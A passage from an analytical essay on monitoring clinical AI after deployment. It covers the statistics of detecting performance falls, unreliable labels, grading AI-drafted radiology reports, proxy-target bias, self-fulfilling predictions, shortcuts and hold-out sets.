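Such a test starts from the null hypothesis that performance is still acceptable. Software calculates how far the new data depart from what this hypothesis predicts and raises an alarm if the gap exceeds a set value. The test can mistakenly raise an alarm when nothing has changed, or miss a real fall in performance. Its power is the chance that it detects a real fall of a given size.

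The paper sets out two tests of overall performance. Let M₀ be a system's performance before release and M₁ its performance now. A deviation test looks for a fall greater than some tolerated amount, τ:

null hypothesis: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

alarm if the data favour: M₀ − M₁ > τ

A specification test ignores the past and checks the system against a fixed minimum, s:

null hypothesis: M₁ ≥ s

alarm if the data favour: M₁ < s

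Neither would detect the system getting worse for young patients and better for old ones by amounts that cancelled out. To detect such changes, Dolin and colleagues propose marking each prediction right or wrong and testing whether the pattern of right and wrong answers across different kinds of patient has changed. An alarm would mean that errors were distributed differently among patients, even if the total number of errors was the same. Identifying which patients now had more errors is a separate task, which the paper lists as an open problem.

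### How long a fall takes to detect

Suppose a hospital uses AI to flag bleeding in the brain on head scans. Validation put its sensitivity at 85%. The hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 75%, and will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. The test is one-sided, since nobody needs an alarm when sensitivity improves. This is a specification test with s set at 85%, and a standard approximation gives the number of patients with bleeding, n, that it needs:

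n = [(z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here p₀ is 0.85 and p₁ is 0.75. The values of z come from the normal curve: z₁ is 1.645 for a 5% false-alarm rate, and z₂ is 0.842 for 80% power. So:

n = [(1.645 × 0.357 + 0.842 × 0.433) / 0.10]² ≈ 91

The hospital would wait for 91 patients with bleeding and raise an alarm if the system had caught 71 or fewer. On average, the system would catch about 77 of them at 85% sensitivity and about 68 at 75%.

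Only patients with bleeding count towards the 91. If the hospital scans 20,000 patients a year and 2% have a bleed, it sees 400 cases a year and reaches 91 in about 12 weeks. A group that makes up 5% of patients, with the same rate of bleeding, has only 20 cases a year, so the same test for that group takes over four and a half years.

The size of the fall matters even more, because halving it roughly quadruples the number of cases needed:

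| Sensitivity falls from 85% to | Cases needed | Time for all patients | Time for a group of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 342 | 45 weeks | 17 years |
| 75% | 91 | 12 weeks | 4.6 years |
| 65% | 25 | 3 weeks | 15 months |

These numbers are ordinary for medical statistics. *powerROC* (2025), which presents a tool for planning validation studies, calculates that estimating a mortality model's AUC with a 95% confidence interval 0.1 wide requires data from 450 patients, 90 of whom died.

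During the 12 weeks, a system whose sensitivity has fallen to 75% misses about 23 of the 91 bleeds, nine more than it would have missed at 85%. The small group would also have about nine extra misses before its test was complete, but over four and a half years, so anyone would be much less likely to notice them in the meantime.

The example understates how long detection can take, for a few reasons. It assumes that the fall happens at the start of a 12-week window. If it happens halfway through, the chance of an alarm at the end of that window is only a little over one in three. The example also treats 85% as exact, although validation only estimated it. A deviation test that allowed for this, with equal numbers of cases before and after release and no tolerated fall, would need about 197 cases in each period. Tolerating small falls is sensible, since they may not matter clinically, but it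 slows detection. If the hospital raised an alarm only for a fall below 80%, detecting a fall to 75% would take about 420 cases, or just over a year.

### Checking often and checking many groups

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. A hospital that runs a fresh test every quarter has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the system never changes. If it tests ten separate groups once each, the chance is about 40%. Staff who keep investigating false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously.

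The simplest remedy is to make each test stricter. To keep the overall false-alarm rate for ten groups at 5%, the hospital could allow each test only 0.5%. But each group would then need 165 cases instead of 91, which would delay the detection of real harm most in small groups. The group with 20 cases a year would take over eight years to collect that many.

Dolin and colleagues point to less wasteful methods. Some control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false, instead of trying to prevent any false alarm. Some remain valid however often the hospital checks the results, so it can check as cases arrive and stop early if the fall is large.

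An older method, the cumulative sum chart, also updates with every case. To detect a fall in sensitivity from 85% to 75%, the hospital would add 0.51 to a running total for each missed bleed and subtract 0.13 for each one caught, never letting the total go below zero. The total tends to return to zero while sensitivity stays at 85% but tends to climb if sensitivity falls to 75%, and an alarm follows when it passes a limit. Setting the limit involves the same trade-off, because a lower one gives quicker detection but more false alarms. The FAMOS researchers used these charts, adjusted for patients' differing risks, on the outputs of the two chest X-ray applications and found few episodes of drift.

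Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests assume patients within each period are independent of one another, an assumption that an outbreak or a faulty scanner would violate. Ninety-one linked cases contain less information than 91 independent ones, so the actual wait could be longer. Performance often declines gradually, and they note that detecting a slow decline within a subgroup is still an open problem. The framework doesn't establish what caused a failure. It also doesn't cover effects on treatment or patients' outcomes, which Dolin and colleagues say hospitals should track as well.

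Dolin and colleagues also consider letting a model keep learning from new patients, so that it adapts to drift without anyone having to detect it first. They argue that this also needs frequent labels and that a constantly changing model is harder to audit. The model could also adapt to random noise and get worse without anyone noticing.

### Late, missing and substitute labels

The 12-week wait in the example holds only if the hospital learns at once who had a bleed. If confirmation takes a month, the result arrives after about 16 weeks. Delay can also make the label less accurate. CathEF, another model on PACS-AI, estimates from X-ray video how well the heart pumps, and researchers checked it against ultrasound scans done within seven days. Its measured performance was lower when the ultrasound came more than two days later, possibly because the patient's heart had changed in between.

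Missing labels stretch the wait in proportion. If only half of patients with a bleed get a usable label, 12 weeks become about 24, and the small group waits nine years. That is the harmless case, in which labels go missing at random. Often they don't, because a patient whom the system fails to flag may get less attention from doctors. Suppose 100 patients have a bleed and the system catches 75 of them. If doctors later discover only 13 of the other 25, the records show 88 bleeds, of which the system caught 75. Measured sensitivity is 85%, and the fall has vanished. (Treatment prompted by a correct prediction can also prevent the outcome that would have confirmed it, which is a further problem.)

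A hospital could avoid this by having experts label a sample of patients regardless of the system's output. But with 2% prevalence, a random sample would need about 4,550 patients to include 91 bleeds. Label-efficient sampling is meant to use experts' time better, for instance by choosing the patients for whom the model's predictions are least certain. Dolin and colleagues cite methods that do this while keeping the false-alarm rate valid. The hospital needs such a method because a sample of difficult patients would otherwise make any system look bad.

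Radiology departments can monitor AI with less work, because a radiologist usually writes a report on every scan anyway. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five professional societies, acknowledges that hospitals can't calculate sensitivity in real time and suggests comparing the AI's output with the radiologist's final report instead.

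The American College of Radiology (ACR) has built a national registry, Assess-AI, on this idea and launched it in November 2024 (*American College of Radiology Launches Landmark Artificial Intelligence Quality Registry*, ACR, 2024). Hospitals send in the AI's results and radiology reports stripped of patients' names. ACR tells participants that commercial large language models then extract the findings from each report to create a "surrogate ground truth". In *Helping Hospital Administrators Advance Responsible AI in Medical Imaging*, Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten present the registry as a remedy for gaps in surveillance that many organisations discover only after they start using AI.

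Other groups have built similar systems. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) used several language models together to judge a commercial triage tool on 29,766 head scans from 14 hospitals, because single models vary in how well they read reports. *Using a Large Language Model for Postdeployment Monitoring of FDA-Approved Artificial Intelligence*, a study abstract on the website of the imaging-AI vendor Aidoc, covers 11,999 chest scans from patients checked for blood clots in the lungs. A language model compared the reports with the AI's outputs, and radiologists reviewed the disagreements. The researchers defined drift as a disagreement rate that stayed above its expected range, a sensible way to avoid reacting to a brief spike.

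When a condition is rare, small errors in reading reports can greatly distort the AI's measured sensitivity. In the example of 20,000 head scans, suppose the language model recognises all 400 reports of bleeding but also wrongly finds bleeding in 1% of the other 19,600, creating 196 false cases. If the AI flags 5% of the scans in those false cases, its measured sensitivity is about 59% when its true sensitivity is 85%. The hospital could still monitor changes from 59%, provided it had measured its baseline in the same way. But a true fall to 75% would appear as a fall to 52%, and detecting it would take nearly 30 weeks instead of 12.

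Reports are also flawed as labels because the radiologist may have seen the AI's answer before writing them. At one of the two FAMOS trusts, agreement between humans and AI rose over three months, and the researchers suggested automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. The rise could equally mean that the AI had improved. If the radiologist and the AI both miss a bleed, nobody reviews the scan because they agree.

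If AI reports some scans alone, there is no radiologist's report to compare its report with. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that AI has called normal. This would restore an independent label for the sampled X-rays, but radiologists would have to do some of the work that the AI was meant to save.

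### What pooling hospitals can and can't speed up

If ten hospitals like the one in the example combined their data, the small group would have 200 cases a year instead of 20. Detecting a fall to 75% would take about 24 weeks instead of four and a half years. For small groups and rare diseases, combining data is probably the only way to detect harm in a reasonable time.

Pooling helps only if the hospitals share the problem, as they might after a faulty update from the vendor. If sensitivity falls to 75% at one of the ten hospitals, the pooled figure drops by one percentage point, and detecting that would take about 8,000 cases, or two years. The affected hospital would have found the fall in its own data in 12 weeks. So hospitals need to test both the pooled data and their own. According to ACR's *Assess-AI* page, participants can compare their results with those of similar facilities, which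 could show that one hospital's results differ from the rest. Not every such scheme requires hospitals to move patients' records. The FAMOS system, for example, processes data locally at each trust.

### Early results from PACS-AI

Published monitoring tools are often only prototypes. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of such tools across many industries and found that more of the studies proposed designs than evaluated tools in realistic use. PACS-AI does have some figures from a working hospital, the Montreal Heart Institute.

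Between 6 June and 22 July 2026, three models there received 607 jobs from 413 heart X-ray studies and completed 515. The other 92 all failed because the study contained no images of the type the model needed. This is a best case for monitoring, since detecting the fault required no medical label, the log recorded a reason for each failure, and staff could find the cause within weeks.

Clinicians' opinions of the outputs were harder to interpret. Over 13 weeks they gave 638 ratings, of which 498 (78%) were positive. The 140 negative ratings included 41 for a missed finding that mattered clinically and 33 for disagreement over a measurement, complaints specific enough for a hospital to act on. But clinicians rated only 14.9% of the reports the models returned. Kadoury and colleagues say that clinicians more often review flagged cases and cases where they disagree with the model, so the 78%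 approval rate is not an unbiased estimate of accuracy. The 41 complaints about missed findings can't be used to calculate sensitivity either, because nobody knows how many findings the models missed in the unrated reports.

PACS-AI also recalculates each model's performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity, and scanning method. This is good design, but estimates for small groups are still imprecise. CathEF's prospective study had 207 patients and DeepRV's had 82, too few to show much about how either model performs in any minority group.

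### When the output is free text

The monitoring methods described so far depend on marking each output right or wrong. A drafted radiology report is hard to mark this way because it may describe one abnormality correctly, put another on the wrong side, leave out a third and invent a fourth. Two good radiologists would also word the same findings differently. Dolin and colleagues leave text-generating models out of their framework, and note that such models can give different outputs for the same input and that their behaviour may shift as people change their prompts.

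Logging is the easy part of monitoring. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* describes a hospital system that drafts X-ray reports within seconds and records all its activity in a monitoring database. The hospital has to keep the exact text the radiologist saw, because rerunning the model might produce different text.

Scoring a written report numerically requires breaking it into findings. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to extract the findings from an AI report and a human reference report, match those that mean the same thing, and grade each match on ten clinical attributes. It also rates every finding, matched or not, for clinical importance. A hospital could then track missed findings and invented ones separately, with tests like those above. It would have to account for several findings coming from the same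 patient, since these aren't independent.

Corbière and colleagues also compared report-writing models with a template that describes every scan as normal without looking at the image. Most models for CT scans made more significant errors than the template because they added more unsupported findings than correct ones. Several chest X-ray models beat the template. Hospitals could run the same comparison, since fluent reports can easily look better than they are.

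The score can change for reasons unrelated to the AI. *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026) examines how automated scores depend on the human-written reference report, by rewriting real chest X-ray reports in the various styles that radiologists use. If a hospital introduced a new reporting template, its monitoring might show a fall in quality when only the reference had changed. If a radiologist produces the reference by editing the AI's own draft, the score can be too high, because any error the radiologist overlooked will count as correct.

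Language models that grade reports need checking as well. *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* (Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues, 2026) tested both models without giving them worked examples. Newer models may do better, but a hospital can't assume they will on its own reports. It needs clinicians to grade a random sample by hand, and again whenever the vendor changes the grading model, because a change in scores could come from the new grader as easily as from a new fault in the system it grades.

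## Which ethical failures can monitoring miss even with unlimited data?

Some failures would stay hidden however many patients a hospital monitored. If the model was trained to predict the wrong thing, or if acting on its predictions changes the outcomes, predictions and recorded outcomes can match well while the system harms patients. Other failures, such as using records without permission, don't show up in the predictions or the outcomes. More data does help in other cases. For example, if a hospital would need years to learn whether its AI misses bleeds in a small group of patients, it can pool records with other hospitals.

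### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

Many US health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments, to patients with complex health needs. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to decide who should get them. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one commercial algorithm used for this in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the US each year.

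The study used 2013 to 2015 data from a large academic hospital on 6,079 primary care patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The algorithm scored each patient from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

The programme was meant to help people with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Cost was a proxy target, a measurable quantity that developers train a model to predict in place of what clinicians care about. The choice seemed reasonable because sicker patients usually cost more and the programme aimed partly to save money.

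Black and White patients with similar algorithm scores went on to have similar care costs. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they averaged $35,541 and $34,059. A hospital that compared predicted with actual costs would have found good calibration in both groups, and data from more patients would only have made it more confident in that finding.

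Obermeyer and colleagues also compared the scores with patients' health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. For the same number of chronic conditions, a Black patient's care cost $1,801 less a year, so an accurate prediction of cost ranked Black patients too low for their level of illness. The researchers suggest that poverty, discrimination and lower trust in the health system may all contribute to this cost gap. They simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

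To see how much the label mattered, they trained three new models in the same way and changed only what each one predicted. They then looked at the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest:

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
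| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models performed reasonably well on all the outcomes, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on its own data from 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the label to an index that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

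Doctors' involvement corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score level.

This study can fairly be counted as a success for monitoring, since the researchers found the bias by auditing a system in use, without needing to trace how the model combined its inputs. A review before release could easily have missed it, because predicting cost was standard in the industry. But the audit worked only because the researchers compared the scores with a measure of health that the algorithm was not built to predict. To explain the bias, they also had to know what the algorithm was trained to predict, which outsiders can rarely find out for a proprietary product.

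Even their measure of health may have understated the problem. A patient needs to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, so people with poor access to care probably have more illness than their records show.

Sepsis alerts have a similar weakness, because the Sepsis-3 label depends on clinicians suspecting an infection. If clinicians and the alert both miss a case, monitoring records a correct prediction. If clinicians were slower to suspect infection in one group of patients, the alert could appear equally accurate for all groups while missing more real sepsis in that one.

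*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) warns of the same problem with language models that grade another system's text against a rubric. If the rubric leaves out some kind of harm, a good grade is no evidence that the harm is absent. The paper recommends that clinicians review fresh cases, including outputs that the grading model rejected.

### Predictions that come true because people act on them

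Outcome feedback occurs when a prediction changes the outcome it predicts by prompting or discouraging treatment. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, distinguish self-fulfilling predictions from self-negating ones. If doctors withdraw life support because a model predicts death, the patient's death confirms the prediction. If a model predicts that a patient will return to hospital and a follow-up visit prevents it, the prediction turns out false.

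van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer people, because the therapy has side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. Unfortunately, fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it helped most.

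Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing tumours. When all of them get radiotherapy, 40 of the first group and 60 of the second survive. If the hospital then withholds radiotherapy from the first group, only 20 of them survive. Nothing changes for the second group, so total deaths rise from 100 to 120.

To calculate the model's AUC, the hospital pairs every survivor with every patient who died and counts ties as half. When everyone was treated, there were 100 survivors and 100 deaths, which makes 10,000 pairs. In 3,600 of these, the survivor had a slow-growing tumour and the patient who died had a fast-growing one, so the model ranked them correctly. In another 4,800, both patients had the same kind of tumour and tied. So:

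AUC before = (3,600 + 2,400) / 10,000 = 0.60

After the change, there are 80 survivors and 120 deaths, or 9,600 pairs. The model ranks 4,800 correctly and 4,000 are ties:

AUC after = (4,800 + 2,000) / 9,600 = 0.71

The model seems to have improved because the gap in survival between the two groups has doubled, which makes patients easier to rank. With a million patients instead of 200, the hospital would only know the 0.71 more precisely.

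Other models can fail in the same way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a treatment helps every kind of patient, and a hospital switches from treating everyone to treating only patients with a good predicted outcome, the model's AUC cannot fall. Yet the patients who lose the treatment do worse. This result holds however well the model performed in validation. In simulations, the team found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1, even without unusually strong treatment effects.

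Calibration is more sensitive to this kind of harm. The model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and only 20% now survive, so a calibration check would show a large discrepancy. But van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model well calibrated on past data stays calibrated in use only if, for every kind of patient, either the treatment decision has not changed or the treatment makes no difference. A model that improves care therefore loses its calibration too. The hospital can't tell from the discrepancy alone whether the model is helping patients, harming them, or being used on patients who have become sicker.

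Updating the model, the usual response to poor calibration, makes things worse here. If the developer changes it to predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumours, its predictions become accurate again. The model is then well calibrated and has a higher AUC than before, but the hospital has 20 extra deaths among every 200 patients.

Updating a model can also entrench a decision to withhold care. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a hypothetical model for allocating ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. The hospital refuses ECMO to anyone with a predicted chance of survival below 10%. The model predicts 9% for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. When the developer retrains the model on these deaths, the prediction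 drops to 0%. ECMO might meanwhile have improved enough to save such patients, but the hospital would have no way of finding out.

A self-fulfilling prediction can be a problem even when it doesn't change who survives. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* also counts predictions as self-fulfilling when they change only how an outcome comes about. For example, doctors might respond to a prediction of death by withdrawing treatment from a patient who would have died anyway. That patient's record looks the same as the record of someone whom treatment would have saved, so doctors can't learn from it which patients they were right about.

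### A useful alert that appears to fail

Balcarcel and colleagues also describe the reverse case. A model predicts that a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the blood pressure never drops. The prediction was useful, but monitoring counts it as a false alarm.

Suppose the model flags 100 patients and leaves another 100 unflagged. Without early treatment, 60 of the flagged patients and 20 of the others would have a dangerous drop in blood pressure. With the alert in use, early treatment halves the number in the flagged group to 30. The performance figures all get worse:

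| | Nobody acts on the alert | Clinicians act on the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a dangerous drop | 80 | 50 |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 60% |
| Alerts that prove true | 60% | 30% |
| AUC | 0.71 | 0.57 |

A hospital that tests for falls in sensitivity will eventually get an alarm, and more data will make it more confident that the fall is real. If the hospital then switches the alert off, 30 more patients in every 200 will have a dangerous drop. If the developer instead retrains the model on these records, the new model will estimate a 60% risk as 30%, because it will learn from patients whom treatment had already protected.

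Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that a model's discrimination can look poor partly because the model is helping, and they cite a 2021 outside test of Epic's first sepsis model as a possible example. Late warnings could explain that poor performance equally well. A silent trial like the one at Tufts avoids the ambiguity because clinicians can't act on scores they never see, but only until the hospital turns the alert on.

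Someone who knows which patients were treated before the model arrived can sometimes work out what a change in AUC means. van Amsterdam and colleagues give the following rules:

| How the hospital uses the model | Treatment before the model | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats patients likely to have a good outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Treats patients likely to have a good outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
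| Treats patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Treats patients at high risk of a bad outcome | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy model belongs in the first row and the blood-pressure alert in the last. These rules assume that the model sorts patients into two groups, that the mix of patients stays the same, and that the hospital previously treated everybody or nobody. Few hospitals meet the last condition, since doctors treated some patients for sepsis long before they had alerts. The team recommends using the rules only to judge a model after a hospital has already introduced it without proper evaluation.

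### Estimating what would have happened otherwise

A more general remedy is to estimate how patients would have fared under a different treatment. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) apply this to a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. If clinicians arrange follow-up visits for patients rated high-risk, the share of predictions that prove true will be too low for those patients and too high for patients rated low-risk. Statisticians can adjust for this by comparing similar patients who did and didn't get a follow-up visit.

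The adjustment needs patients of every kind to receive each option sometimes. In the radiotherapy example, no patient with a fast-growing tumour gets treated any more, so even unlimited data from the hospital would not show how treatment would affect them. Some doctors may ignore the model and treat such a patient anyway. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests using these cases, and giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. However, doctors probably make exceptions for patients who seem unusually fit, and may not record why.

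Records often leave out how the model affected care. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates three steps: whether the recommendation entered the clinician's decision, what the clinician then decided, and what treatment the patient received. Hospitals usually record the last step. If a patient with a high sepsis score gets antibiotics, the clinician may have followed the alert or chosen them without looking at it. Knowing how often clinicians follow the alert isn't enough to determine its effects either, because ignoring it for the sickest patients has different consequences from ignoring it for the healthiest.

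Heavy reliance on a model may also make it harder to monitor. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, explain that monitoring that ignores treatment can produce too many false alarms, partly because the untreated patients are mostly those with low predicted risk. They also used simulations to explore how trusting a model too much may delay detecting a real decline in its performance. One likely reason is that if clinicians treat almost everyone the model flags, few untreated high-risk patients remain to check its predictions against.

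Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose finding out before release whether predictions affect outcomes. Their method assigns each case a prediction at random, whatever the patient is like, and compares what happens to the two groups. As in a randomised trial of a drug, any systematic difference in outcomes must then come from how people respond to the prediction. In the simplest version, if a and b are the two groups' survival rates, the number of patients needed in each group is:

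N = χ² × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

With a 5% chance of a false alarm, χ² is 3.84, and for survival rates of 40% and 20%, N is 41. That is a bare minimum, because the expected result falls exactly on the borderline of significance and the test would miss the effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about 82 patients per group. For a difference of only two percentage points, the formula gives about 4,570. Gower-Winter and Krempl call settings where the required number exceeds what anyone can collect "regions of indistinguishability".

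The method would be hard to defend in the radiotherapy example. Randomly labelling patients "poor prospect" would deny them a treatment that helps them, and with 82 people in that group, about 16 would die who would otherwise have lived. The method is easier to justify where a wrong prediction has a minor consequence, such as an unnecessary phone call.

### Commitments that leave no trace in the outputs

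An alert's scores can't show whether patients agreed to share their records, so an auditor has to check consent separately, under local rules. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) explains that UK law does not necessarily require patients' consent before someone trains a prediction model on their health records, although patients can opt out of having their data used for research. A UK auditor would compare the list of patients who had opted out with the records the developer used. If any of those patients were included, the developer could delete their records, but the model would already have learned from them.

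Monitoring might catch some privacy failures. For example, a model that writes text might reproduce part of a patient's record, and a reviewer might notice. But no clinical output would show that an employee had copied the training data or that a contractor had kept it too long.

Monitoring can also miss cases where patients lose their standing to contest a judgement. *Epistemic (in)justice, social identity and the Black Box problem in patient care* (Khan and Ewuoso, 2024) draws on Fricker's idea of testimonial injustice, which means giving someone's word too little credit because of prejudice about who they are. Suppose a patient says she feels much worse than yesterday, and a nurse who already doubts her sees a low sepsis risk score and stops listening. If the patient doesn't have sepsis, monitoring counts the score as correct. She may still have a legitimate complaint because nobody took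 her account seriously, and this could happen to every patient even if the system were always right.

Khan and Ewuoso also argue that black-box AI creates a responsibility gap, because people are responsible for an action only if they control it and know what they are doing, and clinicians who rely on a black box meet neither condition. This seems too strong. A doctor usually controls whether to follow a recommendation, and a hospital controls whether to install the system and can find out how often it fails. Patients may struggle to find someone who accepts responsibility, but someone may still be responsible. Either way, monitoring the alert's outputs can't show whether a hospital has put someone in charge of it.

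### Right answers that depend on a shortcut

A model takes a shortcut when it relies on something that accompanies the right answer in its data but isn't a sign of the disease. Suppose developers train a model to find collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, which is visible on later X-rays, so the model may learn to detect drains.

Suppose a hospital uses this model on 100 patients with a collapsed lung, 80 of whom already have a drain. The model flags all 80 but only 5 of the other 20. Its sensitivity is 85%, and will stay near 85% as long as the mix of patients stays the same. But its sensitivity is only 25% for the untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. If the hospital starts using the model in its emergency department, where hardly anyone has a drain, overall sensitivity will fall towards 25%.

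With enough data, a hospital could expose this shortcut by comparing results for X-rays with and without drains, but somebody would first have to think of drains and record them. Averages by age, sex and race, the groups hospitals are most likely to check, could all look fine.

Monitoring performance alone cannot detect some of the shortcuts a model learns until conditions change. If every patient with a certain disease is scanned on the same machine, a model might learn to recognise images from that machine. While this continues, no patient's result will distinguish this model from one that recognises the disease. When the hospital replaces the machine, the model could fail for nearly everyone at once. Monitoring would probably detect a failure that large quickly, but only after it had begun to harm patients.

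A reliabilist could rightly count a model's outputs so far as reliable because its shortcut has worked, even if nobody knows why they are reliable. But a hospital also needs to know which changes would make the model unreliable, and someone who doesn't know about the shortcut has no reason to recheck the model when the scanner changes.

### What wider monitoring can add

Most of these examples use a narrow kind of monitoring. Hospitals can also track patients' health, compare patients with and without the alert, collect complaints and audit their own records. Each of these closes some of the gaps.

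Tracking health outcomes would reveal much of the harm in the radiotherapy example, since deaths rose from 100 to 120. It would also have exposed the bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found, if someone had chosen to measure illness rather than spending. But van Amsterdam and colleagues caution that comparing outcomes before and after a model's introduction is prone to well-known biases, because other policies may have changed at the same time or outcomes may already have been improving. In the second case, deaths caused by a model could go unnoticed because better care elsewhere prevented as many.

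Comparing patients with and without the alert over the same period solves that problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider the best design to be a cluster-randomised trial, which gives only some caregivers access to the model. Balcarcel and colleagues agree that such a trial is valuable but point out that it can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. A hospital could instead keep a permanent hold-out set, a group of patients for whom clinicians receive no score. Developers can also retrain the model on this group, because the model hasn't affected these patients' outcomes. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) proves that, under certain simplifying assumptions, the gain in accuracy generally justifies holding patients out.

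The ethical problem with a hold-out set is that withholding scores may harm the patients in it. Chislett and colleagues compare two models. SPARRA predicts whether someone in Scotland will need emergency admission to hospital within a year, and family doctors treat its score as one consideration among many. Withholding the score is unlikely to do much immediate harm, so they think a hold-out set could be justified, possibly without consent. Epic's sepsis model gives warnings that may call for treatment within minutes. They say withholding these warnings, with or without consent, would be a gross violation of research ethics.

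Their verdict on the sepsis model depends on their stated assumption that patients benefit from accurate scores. Lunde's search for outcome evaluations suggests that nobody has established this benefit for most clinical AI. When experts are uncertain whether an alert helps, a patient without it is not clearly worse off, and giving it to everyone is also an experiment, though one without a comparison group. Chislett and colleagues accept that such uncertainty may exist when a model is first introduced. The case for withholding an alert is therefore strongest at the start and weakens as evidence of benefit accumulates.

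Asking patients for consent would make the comparison fairer to them but could bias it. People who volunteer to go without a score tend to differ from those who don't, and a model retrained on volunteers may work less well for groups that rarely volunteer. Asking can also change the care being studied. *Non-linear association between AKI alert detection rate by physicians and medical costs* draws on a trial that randomly assigned 6,030 patients to an electronic alert for acute kidney injury or to usual care. The review boards waived consent because they thought the alert was unlikely to affect patients' welfare, and because telling patients about their kidney injury would have contaminated the usual-care group. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* reports a similar waiver, partly because asking for consent would have acted as an alert.

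These trials show that hospitals can withhold alerts even from patients with a serious condition. But patients took part without being asked, and some went without information about their kidneys that the hospital's software already had. Randomising whole hospitals would at least give everyone at the same hospital the same care, but Chislett and colleagues note that a patient's treatment would then depend on where they live.

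Complaints can reveal problems that no performance figure would, such as a patient whom nobody listened to, but they are a poor measure of how common those problems are. Obermeyer and colleagues remark that many people don't know that health systems use algorithms on them, and patients can't complain about a risk score they have never heard of. A hospital may therefore receive no complaints because its patients are satisfied or because they are uninformed. Telling patients when a score affected their care, and giving them someone to appeal to, would make complaints more informative and go some way towards meeting the commitment itself.

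Audits of contracts, access logs and opt-out lists can check consent and privacy, which monitoring of predictions and outcomes can't. These audits work only if the developer kept good records and lets the auditor see them. An audit after release may also find a violation that nobody can fully undo.

Fairness audits can also conflict with privacy. The cost algorithm did not use race, but Obermeyer and colleagues could find its bias only by linking patients' self-reported race to their diagnoses, test results and insurance claims. A hospital that refused to link such sensitive data would protect its patients' privacy but lose its best means of detecting bias.

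## How well is clinical AI monitored in practice?

Wider monitoring could catch many of the failures that output figures do not show, but only if someone carries it out. Most of the evidence on whether anyone does comes from the United States and consists of reports to the FDA, a national survey of hospitals and a small number of published studies.

### Problems reported to the FDA

The FDA collects reports of harm from medical devices in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). As Price explains, manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals and nursing homes must report deaths and serious injuries. Manufacturers and importers must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again, but hospitals don't have to. The FDA encourages doctors and patients to report too, but they have no direct legal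 duty to do so. Manufacturers submit almost 97% of all reports.

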